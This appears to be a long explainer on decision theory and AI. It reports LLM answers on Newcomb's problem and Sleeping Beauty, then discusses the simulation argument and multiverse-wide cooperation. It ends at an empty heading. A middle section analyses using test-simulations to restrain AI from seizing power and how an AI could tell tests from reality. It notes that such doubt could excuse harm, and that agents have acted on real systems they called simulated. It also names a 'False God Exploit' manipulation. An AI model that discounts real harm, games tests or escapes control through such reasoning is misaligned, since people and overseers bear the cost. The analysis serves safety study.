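- A thirder who follows CDT counts only the bet in front of her. Accepting is worth 2/3 × $10 − 1/3 × $30 = −$3.33, so she refuses.

The follower of EDT has in effect counted the second awakening twice. UDT avoids this mistake because it chooses a policy using the odds before the experiment starts. The survey didn't offer the models any bets, so it doesn't show which of them would make the mistake. The models' answers also weren't entirely firm. After reading a series of posts and receiving some coaching, Claude sometimes became a "double halfer", someone who answers one half both on waking and after learning that it is Monday. It gave this view 55% confidence.

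The blogger then asked whether the models would change their answer to Newcomb's problem in Tomasik's $1,001 version. If p is the predictor's accuracy, one-boxing is worth 1,001p and two-boxing is worth 1,000p + 2,001(1 − p), so one-boxing is better only if p is above 2001/2002, or about 99.95%.

Only six models answered, because Qwen declined to give a personal view when the blogger followed up. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes. DeepSeek had recommended one box for the original problem with 70% confidence, but for the new one it assumed a predictor that is right 99% of the time and recommended both with 95% confidence. Grok calculated the same values as DeepSeek, about $990 for one box and $1,010 for both, but still took one box. Gemini also still took one box but was much less confident than before.

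All three theories recommend taking both boxes when the predictor is 99% accurate. CDT always does, and EDT and FDT do because the expected payoff is $1,010, compared with $990 for taking one box. DeepSeek's switch is therefore what a principled follower of EDT or FDT would do, while Grok's answer doesn't follow from any of the theories. This undercuts the blogger's tentative conclusion that Grok is the more principled of the two, which assumes that a model that switches was probably just choosing the larger payoff.

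Claude also kept to one box. It wrote that if it switched at low stakes, it "wasn't really a principled one-boxer", though it admitted that taking both boxes now felt more tempting. It argued that one-boxing gets $1,001 instead of $1,000. That argument is good only if the predictor almost never errs, which Claude was free to assume because the prompt didn't give the predictor's accuracy. Asking the question at both 99% and 99.99% accuracy would have been more revealing, because a follower of EDT or FDT should take both boxes at 99% and only one at 99.99%, where one-boxing is better by about 80 cents on average.

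The blogger calls the survey an exploration, and it has obvious weaknesses. It collected only a few answers per model. The word "personal" may have influenced the replies, though "what do you think" gave consistent answers. Claude and ChatGPT ran in the blogger's own accounts, which may have stored preferences, but anonymous sessions gave roughly the same results. The later questions were asked in the same chats as the earlier ones, which may have made the answers more consistent. The models' confidence was also unstable. ChatGPT, for example, was sometimes more confident about Sleeping Beauty than about Newcomb's problem and sometimes the reverse.

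The one-boxing result is the best supported, because others have found it with different wording. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* asked nine earlier models whether they would one-box or two-box, and all nine chose one box, although Mistral Small first had to be told to choose. In *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, a model chose one box when Newcomb's problem was one item in a long philosophy questionnaire.

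### EDT or FDT?

EDT and FDT both recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem, so it can't show which of them better describes a model. The seven-model survey tried to separate them with the Smoking Lesion problem, where simple EDT advises against smoking, while CDT and FDT permit it. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023), a mathematical treatment of such puzzles, confirms the result for simple EDT.

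All six models that answered said they would smoke, and all but Kimi were very confident. One-boxing and smoking together match FDT and rule out both CDT and simple EDT, but not the version of EDT in which an agent has already noticed her craving and so learns nothing from her choice. In comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of an earlier Claude model's safety documentation, members of the DTBench team explain that they included very few problems of this kind because EDT's defenders dispute what the theory recommends in them.

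A puzzle called XOR Blackmail distinguishes the theories better. In the version used in DTBench, a scandal would cost the agent $150 million. A perfect predictor sends the agent a letter demanding $100 million only if either there is a scandal or the agent will pay on receiving the letter, but not both. The agent receives the letter and must decide whether to pay.

EDT recommends paying, because an agent who pays learns that there is no scandal and loses $100 million, while one who refuses learns that there is a scandal and loses $150 million. CDT recommends refusing, because paying doesn't prevent the scandal. FDT also recommends refusing, because a policy of refusing costs less on average. If the chance of a scandal is 1%, that policy costs an average of $1.5 million. A policy of paying costs an average of $100.5 million, because the agent still loses $150 million in the 1% of cases with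 a scandal and pays $100 million in the other 99%.

| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking Lesion | XOR Blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CDT** | Two boxes | Smoke | Refuse |
| **Simple EDT** | One box | Don't smoke | Pay |
| **EDT, craving already noticed** | One box | Smoke | Pay |
| **FDT** | One box | Smoke | Refuse |

In a transcript that Anthropic published, Mythos 5 refused to pay. This is weaker evidence of which decision theory it favours than it seems, because Mythos 5 recognised the puzzle, named the Yudkowsky and Soares paper it comes from, recalled that they favour refusing, and wrote "The expected answer: No".

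Anthropic examined the model's other answers to the attitude questions. At the highest effort setting, most transcripts mentioned FDT. In 102 transcripts, Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of these, it concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always gave the answer those theories favoured. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT rather than EDT, and it followed FDT in 10. Anthropic suggests that the apparent trend towards EDT may be a trend towards FDT. These counts depend on the model's own account of what FDT recommends, because DTBench has no expert answers for FDT.

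The DTBench team's analysis of Opus 4.7 gives the FDT explanation less support. Excluding questions that also measure other things, the team found 17 where the model didn't fully agree with EDT. If the model were following FDT, these should mostly have been questions where FDT and EDT differ. But a team member judged that the two theories give the same answer on 13 of them, so on those Opus 4.7 departed from both. One of the 13 was a disguised version of the Smoking Lesion, and the model chose the equivalent of not smoking. This raises doubts about the survey's unanimous answers in favour of smoking, because the survey named the puzzle and the models may have remembered the usual answer.

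Asking models directly gives the clearest result. In the research note *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT as their preferred theory in 100 out of 100 samples. Fable often added that it favoured the broader family of theories popular on LessWrong. None of the nine models in the 2025 survey cited FDT, and some expressed a preference for EDT. The models may have changed in the year between the two studies, but the questions also differed, since the nine models only had to say how many boxes they would take.

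A model that gives the same answer a hundred times may still not act on FDT in a problem it doesn't recognise, as the disguised Smoking Lesion illustrates.

### Why do the models agree?

People who think about Newcomb's problem agree with each other much less than the models do. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 39% favoured two boxes and 31% favoured one. Decision theorists preferred two boxes by 73% to 20%. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that philosophers of computing and information also preferred two boxes, by 50% to 22%, though only 18 of them answered. Larger surveys of other groups tend to show a nearly even split.

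Models also often agree on philosophical questions outside decision theory. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views Do AIs Take?* describes how the philosopher David Freeborn gave the PhilPapers questions to a variety of models and found that they often agreed with each other where philosophers disagree. This may be partly because AI companies imitate each other's methods or train on each other's outputs. If so, seven models taking one box is much weaker evidence for one-boxing than seven people reaching that view independently.

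Training text probably explains much of the models' preference for one-boxing. The academic literature alone would, if anything, lead models to take two boxes, but LessWrong users, who have written a great deal about the problem online, favoured one box by 63% to 7% in a 2013 survey. The models' wording is also evidence of LessWrong's influence. A commenter on *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* noticed that some of them called the predictor "Omega", as LessWrong users do but most philosophers don't. The preference for FDT is further evidence, because Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, is one of the theory's two inventors.

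Human raters' preference for answers that sound cooperative is another possible cause, but there is little evidence for it. If it were the main cause, models should cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, where the choice is explicitly about cooperation, at least as often as they take one box in Newcomb's problem. In pilot tests for the 2025 post, however, cooperating was less popular. Other parts of training can also push models towards CDT, as reinforcement learning on twin dilemmas did with Kimi K2.6.

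Language models might also one-box on the grounds that they are predictable. DeepSeek-R1 gave this reason in the 2025 survey, writing "As an AI, I'm deterministic". A commenter on the seven-model survey thinks all the major models reason this way, because anyone with the same weights and settings could rerun them. The blogger replies that models usually run with some randomness, and that the problem stipulates an accurate predictor anyway. However, CDT recommends taking both boxes even to an agent who is certain that the predictor has foreseen her choice, so being predictable favours one box only for an agent who already rejects CDT.

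CDT can still recommend one-boxing if a model suspects that it is the copy the predictor is running to make the forecast, and if it cares about what the real chooser wins. The copy's choice does cause the box to be filled. Let s be the probability that the model is the copy. One-boxing gains the real chooser $1,000,000 if the model is the copy and costs $1,000 if it isn't, so it is better when s × 1,000,000 > (1 − s) × 1,000, which holds when s is above about one in a thousand. With a prize of $1,001, s would have to be almost a half, so a model that reasoned this way might well switch to two-boxing, as DeepSeek and Kimi did. But the part of DeepSeek's answer that the blogger quotes only compares expected values and doesn't consider whether DeepSeek might be the copy.

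Finally, the models may take one box because that is the right answer. The best evidence for this is that a model agrees with EDT more when it thinks for longer. Its training text and its raters' preferences are the same whether its answer is short or long, so the extra reasoning must contribute to the increase. Careful thought may favour one-boxing, but most decision theorists, who have also thought carefully about the problem, take both boxes. Longer thinking also gives a model more opportunity to recognise a puzzle and recall what its inventors concluded, as Mythos 5 did with XOR Blackmail.

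## What follows if a model takes the simulation argument seriously?

Bostrom's simulation argument assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious and that an advanced civilisation would have a great deal of spare computing power. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) estimates that simulating the mental life of everyone who has ever lived would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet, built to designs that engineers can already describe, could perform about 10⁴² operations a second, so it could do this in one second with about a millionth of its capacity. Simulating the rest of the universe would add little computation, because the program would need to work out the details of an atom or a distant star only when someone observed it.

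### Three alternatives

An ancestor simulation covers a civilisation's history in enough detail for the people in it to be conscious. Bostrom concludes that at least one of these statements is true:

1. Almost no civilisations at our level survive long enough to be able to run ancestor simulations.
2. Almost none of those that survive choose to run many.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours is in a simulation.

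Let p be the share of civilisations at our level that go on to run ancestor simulations, and N the average number that each of those runs. For every real history there are then pN simulated ones, so the fraction of people who are simulated is

f = pN / (pN + 1)

If p = 0.001 and N = 1,000,000, then pN = 1,000 and f is about 0.999. To get f down to 1% with the same N, p would have to be about one in 100 million. This is why the first two alternatives are worded as "almost no" civilisations. If simulating were merely unpopular, f could still be close to 1.

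The argument also needs a step from the fraction f to what a person should believe. Bostrom illustrates this step with a gene that has no noticeable effects. If 30% of people carry the gene, someone who hasn't taken a DNA test should be 30% confident that she carries it. If 99.9% of people like us are simulated, each of us should likewise be 99.9% confident of being simulated, provided that nothing in our experience indicates which group we are in.

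Some facts could indicate whether we are in a simulation. In *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) imagine that all civilisations that ever run ancestor simulations do so within a year of building their first 1 MHz processor, and shut down any simulation whose inhabitants take much longer. If this were true, we could infer that we are probably real, because we built our first 1 MHz processor in the 1970s and still can't run ancestor simulations. Bostrom and Kulczycki know of no actual fact that would support the same inference.

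Bostrom and Kulczycki's main purpose was to fix a mistake in the formula, which assumes that civilisations that run simulations have had about as many people as those that don't. Suppose there are only two civilisations. One runs ten simulations of its 100 billion ancestors, and the other dies out after 9,900 billion people have lived. Half of the civilisations run simulations (p = 0.5), and those that do run ten on average (N = 10), so the formula gives f = 5/6, or 83%. But 1,000 billion people are simulated and 10,000 billion are real, so the true fraction is 9%. The simplest patch is to assume that the two kinds of civilisation don't differ in population by an astronomical factor. The conclusion would still hold if they differed by a factor of a million. A civilisation would need 20 billion people at a time for around 100 million years to reach a million times the number of humans born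 so far, without dying out or learning to run simulations.

Someone can accept all of this and still think we are probably not simulated, if they believe the first or second alternative. In 2003, Bostrom suggested dividing one's confidence roughly evenly among the three. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, gives the third a "substantial probability" but declines to give a number. Scientific American's *Do We Live in a Simulation?* puts the chances at about 50–50 in its headline.

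### The self-indication assumption

These estimates change a great deal if one's own existence counts as evidence. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), one should favour a hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers it implies. Suppose someone is unsure whether she lives in a world where nobody runs simulations or in one where p = 0.001 and N = 1,000,000, and she gives the second a probability of only 1% before counting observers. The second world has 1,001 times as many people with experiences like hers, so SIA raises its probability to about 91%.

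- Without SIA, her credence in being simulated is 0.01 × 0.999, or about 1%.
- With SIA, the second world gets a weight of 0.01 × 1,001 = 10.01, and the first gets 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. Her credence in the second world, and in being simulated, rises to about 91%.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) also favours a universe big enough to contain many alien civilisations. Bostrom therefore lists SIA among the considerations that make a cosmic host more likely, but notes that other theories of anthropic reasoning reject it.

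The same rule gives the thirder's answer when applied to Sleeping Beauty's awakenings. Heads has one awakening and tails has two, so the weights are ½ × 1 and ½ × 2, and heads gets one third. *SIA > SSA, part 1*, a post defending SIA against a rival principle, describes SIA as "thirding" to a first approximation. But a thirder doesn't have to accept SIA. She may be relying only on the frequencies in a repeated experiment, and that reasoning doesn't extend to the creation of the universe, which nobody can repeat.

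She may also dislike what SIA implies. In a well-known objection, physicists have two equally well-supported theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers. A philosopher who follows SIA tells them they don't need an experiment, because the theory with more observers is almost certainly true. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, asks what the observers in such cases should do, without first assigning probabilities to who they are. He finds that the right decision depends on whether they are selfish or care about each other.

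Counting also doesn't work if the universe is infinite, since there may be infinitely many simulated and unsimulated people. In the FAQ, Bostrom suggests measuring the fraction of observers inside a sphere who are simulated and seeing what it approaches as the sphere grows.

### What models say about being simulated

No careful study has measured how likely language models think it is that we are simulated. In the closest research, *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) asked eight models 42 questions, ten times each, on topics such as human nature, truth, deity and the cosmos. None of the topics they list is about simulation. They found that a prompt as short as "You are a philosopher" moved models towards the view that reality is spiritual, so answers about simulation may well depend on the role a prompt gives the model.

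The direct evidence is informal. Opper, an AI vendor, publishes "roundtables" in which several models answer a question once and sometimes read each other's replies. In Opper's *What are the odds that we are just an AI simulation?*, Grok 4.3 put the odds "plausibly above 50 percent". Claude Opus 4.7 suggested 20–50% for someone who accepts Bostrom's premises, but called "genuinely unknown" the most honest answer. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro declined to give a number. Gemini 3.1 Pro at first leaned towards high odds, but called them "entirely unquantifiable" after reading GPT-5.5's answer.

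Other sessions show how much the answers depend on the question. All seven models in Opper's *Are we living in a simulation?* voted "no". In Opper's *Are we living in simulation?*, where "maybe" was an option, all six models that voted chose it. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took part in both. GPT-5.4 called "no" the most defensible position in the first session and wrote in the second that a firm "no" overstates certainty. All six models in Opper's *Is it possible that we exist in simulation?* agreed that it is possible. Grok 4.3 had put the odds above 50% in the open debate, but it and three other models voted "no" in Opper's *Would you say the chances Life is a simulation are higher than 50%?*.

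Each model answered only once per session, so some of these reversals could be chance. But the models voted unanimously for different answers in different sessions, which suggests that the answer options affected the results. "No" may also have meant only "not proven". Either way, the figures from these sessions are not reliable measures of a model's credence.

Gemini 3.1 Pro voted "no" partly because simulating every particle might take a computer larger than the universe, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised a similar doubt. Bostrom answered this objection in 2003 by pointing out that a simulation needs only the detail its inhabitants check. Several models also cited the lack of evidence that we are simulated. But anyone confident that we aren't simulated must reject one of the argument's assumptions or be confident in its first or second alternative. None of the seven models that voted "no" defended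 either one. DeepSeek V4 Pro came closest to this point when it wrote that the argument shifts the burden of proof.

Researchers could check for this inconsistency by asking a model for the probability of each alternative separately. They could also ask whether the model applies SIA to universes as well as awakenings. DeepSeek V3.2 answered one third in the Sleeping Beauty survey and voted "no" in Opper's poll. Those answers are compatible if it rejects SIA outside the puzzle or assigns an extremely low probability to worlds with many simulations, but nobody has asked it about either possibility.

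Models have said more interesting things in longer discussions. In one of the conversations about Bostrom's cosmic host paper, Claude Opus 4.1 pointed out that deferring to simulators and deferring to powerful aliens require entirely different justifications. This is a good objection to treating the two as members of one host. Humans might respect distant aliens' wishes as part of a bargain, because each side controls something the other cares about. A simulator already controls everything here, so we have little to bargain with. A case for obeying it would need another basis, such as fear of punishment or a duty to whoever made us, and that duty wouldn't apply to aliens.

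Gemini raised a practical problem, which it called the "False God Exploit". If an AI defers to higher powers, an attacker might be able to make it do whatever they like, for example by convincing it that they speak for the simulators.

### Would an uncertain AI behave well?

Bostrom suggested in 2003 that uncertainty about whether we are simulated could improve behaviour. If nobody can be sure they aren't simulated, everyone, including the one civilisation that isn't, has to consider that a simulator may reward or punish what they do. That civilisation's reason to behave ethically gives the civilisations it simulates a further reason, and so on, in what he called a "virtuous circle".

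Some AI researchers have proposed using the same idea to control AI. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, a page on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes this plan and rejects it. Developers would train an AI in a small simulation, release it into a larger one, and repeat this until the AI could no longer be sure that any world was real. When it had a real chance to seize power, it might hold back in case it was still being tested. In a more ambitious version, today's developers would do nothing. Civilisations that survived the creation of AI would later simulate many young AIs and reward those that spared their makers, so a real AI couldn't rule out being in one of these simulations.

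An AI might also have more reason than an ordinary person to suspect that it is simulated. In the FAQ, Bostrom considers whether this is true of exceptional people, since simulators may find them more interesting and simulate them more often. He calls the reasoning "murky", but if it applies to celebrities, it should also apply to the first superintelligence.

Let s be the probability that the AI is in a test that rewards restraint, R the reward, and G what the AI would gain by acting if the world is real. Restraint pays when

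s·R > (1 − s)·G

which means that s must be greater than G / (R + G). For R = 5 and G = 100, s must exceed about 0.95. Equivalently, there must be more than 20 such tests for every real opportunity. If the AI also expects to lose 15 points for acting in a test, perhaps because its developers would shut it down, the left-hand side becomes s × 20 and the threshold falls to 0.83. But G might be control of a whole planet or much more, and then even a generous reward requires s to be very close to 1.

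Armstrong's point about selfishness matters here too, because R has to be something the AI values. If the reward is a longer life inside the simulation, an AI that wants to survive might hold back to get it. But an AI that cares only about how many factories exist in the real world gains nothing from that reward, so R = 0 and no number of tests will restrain it. Simulators would have to reward such an AI with real factories.

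### How the same doubt can excuse harm

The calculation applies to a self-interested AI. An agent that cares about other people may become more dangerous as s rises, because it discounts the harm it might do.

Suppose that such an agent values finishing a task at 10 points, whether or not the world is real. Finishing it would do 100 points of harm to real people, but none if the world is a test and the people are only scripts. If the agent is sure that the world is real, it refuses. At s = 0.96, the expected harm is only 0.04 × 100 = 4 points, which is less than the 10 points it gains, so it goes ahead. At the same value of s, the selfish AI holds back, because 0.96 × 5 = 4.8 is more than 0.04 × 100 = 4. Making an AI doubt that its world is real could therefore restrain a selfish system but lead one that cares about people to harm them. Some AI agents have already acted on real systems that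 they called simulated.

The discount is legitimate only if nobody in the simulation can be hurt. Chalmers argues in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously* that life in a perfect simulation can be roughly as good as life outside one. If so, it can presumably also go as badly, and harming a conscious simulated person is as wrong as harming someone outside a simulation. In the example, let c be the probability that a simulated world has conscious inhabitants who would suffer the same harm. The expected harm at s = 0.96 is then 4 + 96c, which exceeds the 10-point benefit when c is above about 6%. The people in Bostrom's ancestor simulations are conscious by definition, so an agent that thinks it might be in one still has no excuse for carelessness.

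A developer's test is different because its users and companies are fictional, so there is usually no one to hurt. An agent in such a test would be right to think that its action is harmless, but the danger is that it will think the same about an action that does harm. Bostrom advises people who suspect that they are simulated to go on much as before, including by "being kind to other people and animals".

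### Can an AI tell a test from reality?

If Anyone Builds It raises two objections to the idea that the possibility of being in a simulation would restrain an AI. The first is that a capable AI would notice when it was no longer being tested. The real world is large enough to explain how the AI came to exist, and it contains far more computing power than the AI needs to run. Its laws of physics are simple and self-contained, unlike those of a game with an AI added to it. The AI could also run experiments. If it made a brilliant stock trade, intelligent humans might make a billion trades in response over the next day, which developers would find extremely hard to fake.

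Even an imperfect ability to spot tests would considerably weaken an AI's restraint. Suppose an AI faces 99 tests that reward restraint for every real opportunity, so that s starts at 0.99. If only 1% of the tests look real, situations that look real include about one test for each real opportunity, so an AI in one of them should lower s to about 0.5. To keep s at the 0.95 needed for restraint, developers would have to make about a fifth of the tests convincing. Models already recognise many tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that GPT-5 sometimes reasons about being tested and changes its approach to suit the kind of test.

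An advanced civilisation could simulate a large world with a stock market without giving the simulation away. Bostrom says the simulators could fill in details wherever the AI looked, rerun a part that went wrong, or edit the memory of anyone who noticed. In the FAQ, he also advises against experiments to find out whether we are simulated. Simulators who want to learn how real civilisations develop might lose interest in one that had discovered it was simulated, and shut it down. Thinking about the simulation argument doesn't carry this risk, because real civilisations think about it too.

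The second objection applies to these more powerful simulators. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that an AI has no particular reason to think they want it to be kind to humans. Some remote being might be just as upset if the AI spared humanity. In the inequality, s is the probability of being in a simulation that rewards restraint, which may be much lower than the probability of being in any simulation. Suppose an AI is 99% sure it is simulated, and that a share k of simulators reward restraint while the rest are indifferent. With R = 5 and G = 100, holding back is the better choice only if 0.99 × k × 5 > 0.01 × 100, so k must be above about 20%. If some simulators give the same reward for seizing power, the share rewarding restraint must exceed theirs by more than about 20 percentage points.

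There is some reason to think k isn't tiny. Bostrom notes that our simulators might be descendants of earlier humans and might share familiar moral norms. Simulators might also want to save computing power, and he suggests they could step in when a simulated civilisation uses too much, or end the simulation. That would give an AI a reason to stay small, but a small AI could still be cruel to humans.

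The two versions of the proposal therefore fail for different reasons. Developers can make sure that their tests reward kindness, but a capable AI may recognise those tests. An advanced civilisation could build a simulation that no AI would recognise, but the AI would have to guess what that civilisation rewards. The proposal works best on an AI that is too weak to recognise its developers' tests, which is also the kind of AI least likely to be able to take over the world.

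## What is the case for cooperating across a multiverse?

ECL combines an idea about rational choice with an idea about the size of the universe. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) argues that neither idea has much practical importance by itself, but that together they should change how people try to do good.

He starts with a game adapted from one that Douglas Hofstadter published in 1983. Twenty people receive the same letter and must reply with C (cooperate) or D (defect) without consulting each other. A reply of C adds $2 to everyone else's payoff, while D adds $5 to the sender's own. Whatever the others send, a player gets $5 more by sending D. But everyone gets $38 if they all send C, and only $5 if they all send D. The players learn from the letter that they think alike about odd problems like this one, so a follower of EDT treats her own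 C as evidence that the others will send C too. She should send C if doing so raises her estimate of each other player's chance of sending C by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. Hofstadter called this kind of cooperation "superrationality".

### From twenty letters to a multiverse

Oesterheld thinks superrationality rarely matters on Earth, because we usually have better evidence about what other people will do than our own choices can give us. We have no such evidence about civilisations that we can never observe. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) sets out the argument for cooperating with them in roughly these steps:

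- The universe is probably vast or infinite, with enormous numbers of civilisations in regions that can never affect each other. (Writers on ECL call this a "multiverse" even if it is a single very large space.)
- Some of those civilisations probably contain agents very similar to humans, so our choices are evidence about theirs.
- Some of these agents may want different things from us, and each side may be able to serve the other's goals.
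- They can't communicate or enforce an agreement, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma with a great many players.

Oesterheld gives an example of what distant agents could gain by cooperating. Suppose you care only about reducing suffering and live in a world where little suffering remains. You can reduce it a bit further, which is worth 1 to you, or create a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to distant agents who value such things. One of those agents may live in a world that is already as interesting as she could wish, but has wars and animal suffering that she could easily reduce. If you each work on what the other cares about, you each give up very little and gain a great deal.

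Cooperation across a multiverse works only for agents who care about what happens in places they will never see. We can't send resources to a distant alien, but we could create a society here that it would be glad exists.

### When helping pays

Suppose that a civilisation can give up 1 unit of what it values to provide a distant counterpart with b units of what the counterpart values. If deciding to help raises by c the chance that the counterpart helps in return, then helping is worth cb − 1, so it pays when

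cb > 1

With b = 3, helping breaks even at c = 1/3. It gains 0.5 on average at c = 0.5 and loses 0.4 on average at c = 0.2. In the twin prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given earlier, b = 2 and c = 2q − 1, so the threshold is again q > 3/4.

The quantity c is different from the chance that the counterpart will help. If the counterpart is 90% likely to help whatever the civilisation does, c is zero, so even a follower of EDT has no reason of this kind to give anything up.

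Oesterheld argues that even if c is tiny for aliens, it can still matter because there are a great many of them. Suppose that 99.99% of agents don't correlate with us, but that our cooperating raises the probability that each of the remaining billion cooperates by one percentage point. We should then expect 10 million more of them to cooperate if we do.

The large number also multiplies the costs, however, because some of the agents who respond to our choice share our values. When they help strangers, they too give up something we care about. Let N be the number of distant agents who share our values, and suppose that an equal number hold some other set of values. Our decision to help raises the chance of helping by s for each agent with the same values and by d for each agent with different ones. Helping pays when

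N·d·b > 1 + N·s

With N = 1 billion, b = 3 and d = 0.01, the benefit is 30 million. If s is also 0.01, the loss is about 10 million, so helping is worthwhile. If s is 0.05, the loss is about 50 million, so it isn't. The 1 on the right-hand side, which is our own sacrifice, hardly matters at this scale, so the condition is approximately b > s/d. Halving both correlations or multiplying the number of agents by a thousand leaves this condition unchanged. The case for ECL therefore depends on how much more strongly agents correlate with those who share their values than with those who don't.

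### How ECL differs from acausal trade

In acausal trade, each side does something for the other on the condition that the other does its part. The two sides can't communicate, so each has to model the other well enough to predict whether it will do so. Bostrom's example of a powerful civilisation influencing a planet it can't reach comes close to this.

In *Invitation to comment on a draft*, Oesterheld explains that ECL doesn't require anyone to check whether others cooperated, just as a player facing her own copy doesn't have to check. The agents who help us also don't have to be the ones we help. Suppose that A can help only B, B can help only C, and C can help only A. If all three reason alike, A's decision to help B is evidence that C will help A, even though B can't.

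Acausal trade and ECL may also differ in how they respond to information. A commenter on *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a list of common objections and replies, tentatively suggests that learning a lot about one's partner is good for acausal trade and bad for ECL. Another of Oesterheld's examples shows how it can be bad for ECL. A player in the letter game takes her C to the post office, where a clerk with a near-perfect record of predicting replies tells her that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. Her choice is now almost no evidence about theirs, so EDT recommends switching to D. The clerk tells everyone something similar, and nearly everyone defects. EDT would still have recommended D if he had told them all that the others were cooperating. A follower of UDT sends C anyway, because that is the policy she would have chosen before hearing the prediction.

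A superintelligence that learned a lot about distant civilisations might become a better trader, and it might have less reason to cooperate through evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) unless it was updateless.

### Is the correlation of the right kind?

Jim Buhler wrote *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* in 2023 and posted it later with a note that it may not reflect his current views. In it, he accepts that people should engage in ECL in theory but doubts that it should change what they do. He argues that two agents' decisions correlate only if the agents have compatible decision theories, similar ways of forming beliefs, and compatible evidence, and that these conditions are hard to meet. A person may react to the same fact differently depending on her mood or on who tells her, so even the decisions of two versions of her on different days might not correlate.

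Buhler thinks that agents who do meet all these conditions probably have similar origins, and so probably similar values. He compares them to two animals that look and behave exactly alike, for which common ancestry is a likelier explanation than convergent evolution. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, likewise finds it plausible that agents correlate much more with those who share their values. If so, s/d in the inequality would be large, and ECL would recommend helping only when b was even larger.

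Oesterheld replies that a decision theory is compatible with almost any values. Someone who follows EDT might want happiness, art or paperclips. This is a good reason to think that d is above zero, but not that s/d is below b. Nobody knows how to measure either correlation.

Oesterheld thinks it is rare for correlations to be negative, so that our helping makes others less likely to help. If you learned that one randomly chosen agent had cooperated, you would normally expect slightly more cooperation from the rest. There is also a limit to how much agents can oppose each other, because if B always does the opposite of A, and C always does the opposite of B, then C always does the same as A.

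### What would the others want?

A civilisation that correlates with distant agents still has to know how to help them. In a passage that Buhler quotes, Oesterheld concedes that it seems impractical to work out what such agents would want us to do about abortion or mass surveillance. He suggests looking for clues in evolutionary psychology and the study of cultural evolution, and favouring actions that many different value systems would approve of, such as promoting cooperation and moral reflection. He also wants our descendants to engage in ECL, since they should be better at working out what other civilisations want. Buhler answers that the relevant agents are the ones who correlate with us, and that they may not be typical. Someone who guesses their values badly gives up something to help them and may get nothing in return.

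Knowing their values wouldn't settle how much to give each of them. In another example, three players who can't communicate own cake in two flavours. They have these tastes and holdings:

| | Value of a strawberry cake | Value of a vanilla cake | Starts with | Could end with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | 1 | 2 | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla (worth 3) | 1 strawberry, 2 vanilla (worth 5) |
| **Player 2** | 4 | 1 | 3 vanilla (worth 3) | 1 strawberry (worth 4) |
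| **Player 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 strawberry (worth 1) | 2 vanilla (worth 2) |

The exchange leaves everyone better off, but so would infinitely many others, and players who can't communicate have to choose the same one. Oesterheld proposes that all cooperators maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's values. He argues that they would miss some of the gains if each gave extra weight to her own. But the units for measuring each player's values are arbitrary. Multiplying all of Player 2's numbers by 100 describes the same tastes, yet a simple sum would then give her nearly all the cake she wants. Equal weights are meaningful only once the scale is fixed, and distant civilisations would have to fix it in compatible ways.

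### What if causal decision theory is right?

A follower of causal decision theory rejects evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), because her choice can't cause anything in a place she can't reach. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) adds that it would be foolish to cooperate with her, since she wouldn't cooperate in return. ECL can still work for everyone else, but with a smaller group worth cooperating with.

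She does have a reason to cooperate in some related cases. If she knows that someone will copy her tonight and make the copies play the letter game tomorrow, she should commit today to sending C, because that will cause the copies to send it too. But distant civilisations aren't copies of our future selves, so our commitments can't cause them to cooperate. Oesterheld notes a partial exception if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics is true, because the branches that split off after a commitment would inherit it.

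Some philosophers instead use a wager to argue that she should help even if she thinks EDT is probably wrong. Suppose she gives EDT a 5% chance of being right. With the figures used above (b = 3 and both correlations at 0.01), helping gains about 20 million if EDT is right and loses 1 if CDT is right, so the expected gain is about 1 million.

This resembles Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomical reward that you almost certainly won't get. Oesterheld denies that ECL has this structure. Many weak and mostly independent correlations make it very likely that at least some agents respond, just as a box of a million balls almost certainly contains plenty of blue ones if each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue. But his defence doesn't cover the wager, because whether EDT is right is a single question. If EDT is wrong, the follower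 of CDT gains nothing from any of the billion agents.

### Cluelessness

Philosophers call a person clueless about a choice when its possible consequences are so large and so poorly understood that she can't tell whether it does more good than harm. ECL is open to the objection that it leaves us clueless, because the number of agents multiplies any mistake. With b = 3 and d = 0.01, helping gains about 1 million if s/d is 2.9 and loses about 1 million if it is 3.1. Nobody can estimate the ratio that precisely. A choice that influences a billion distant agents might also have effects on them that we haven't thought of. And if the universe is infinite, both sides of the inequality are infinite, so we need another rule to compare them.

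Defenders reply that anyone with acausal influence has it whether or not she thinks about ECL, and that ignoring distant agents is also a choice, with equally unknown effects. This is a fair answer to someone who thinks ignoring ECL is the safe option, but it gives no reason to expect that acting on ECL will turn out well. The Center on Long-Term Risk did some of the original work on ECL but, according to its *Overview* of the subject, does not currently treat it as a research priority.

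### The cosmic host

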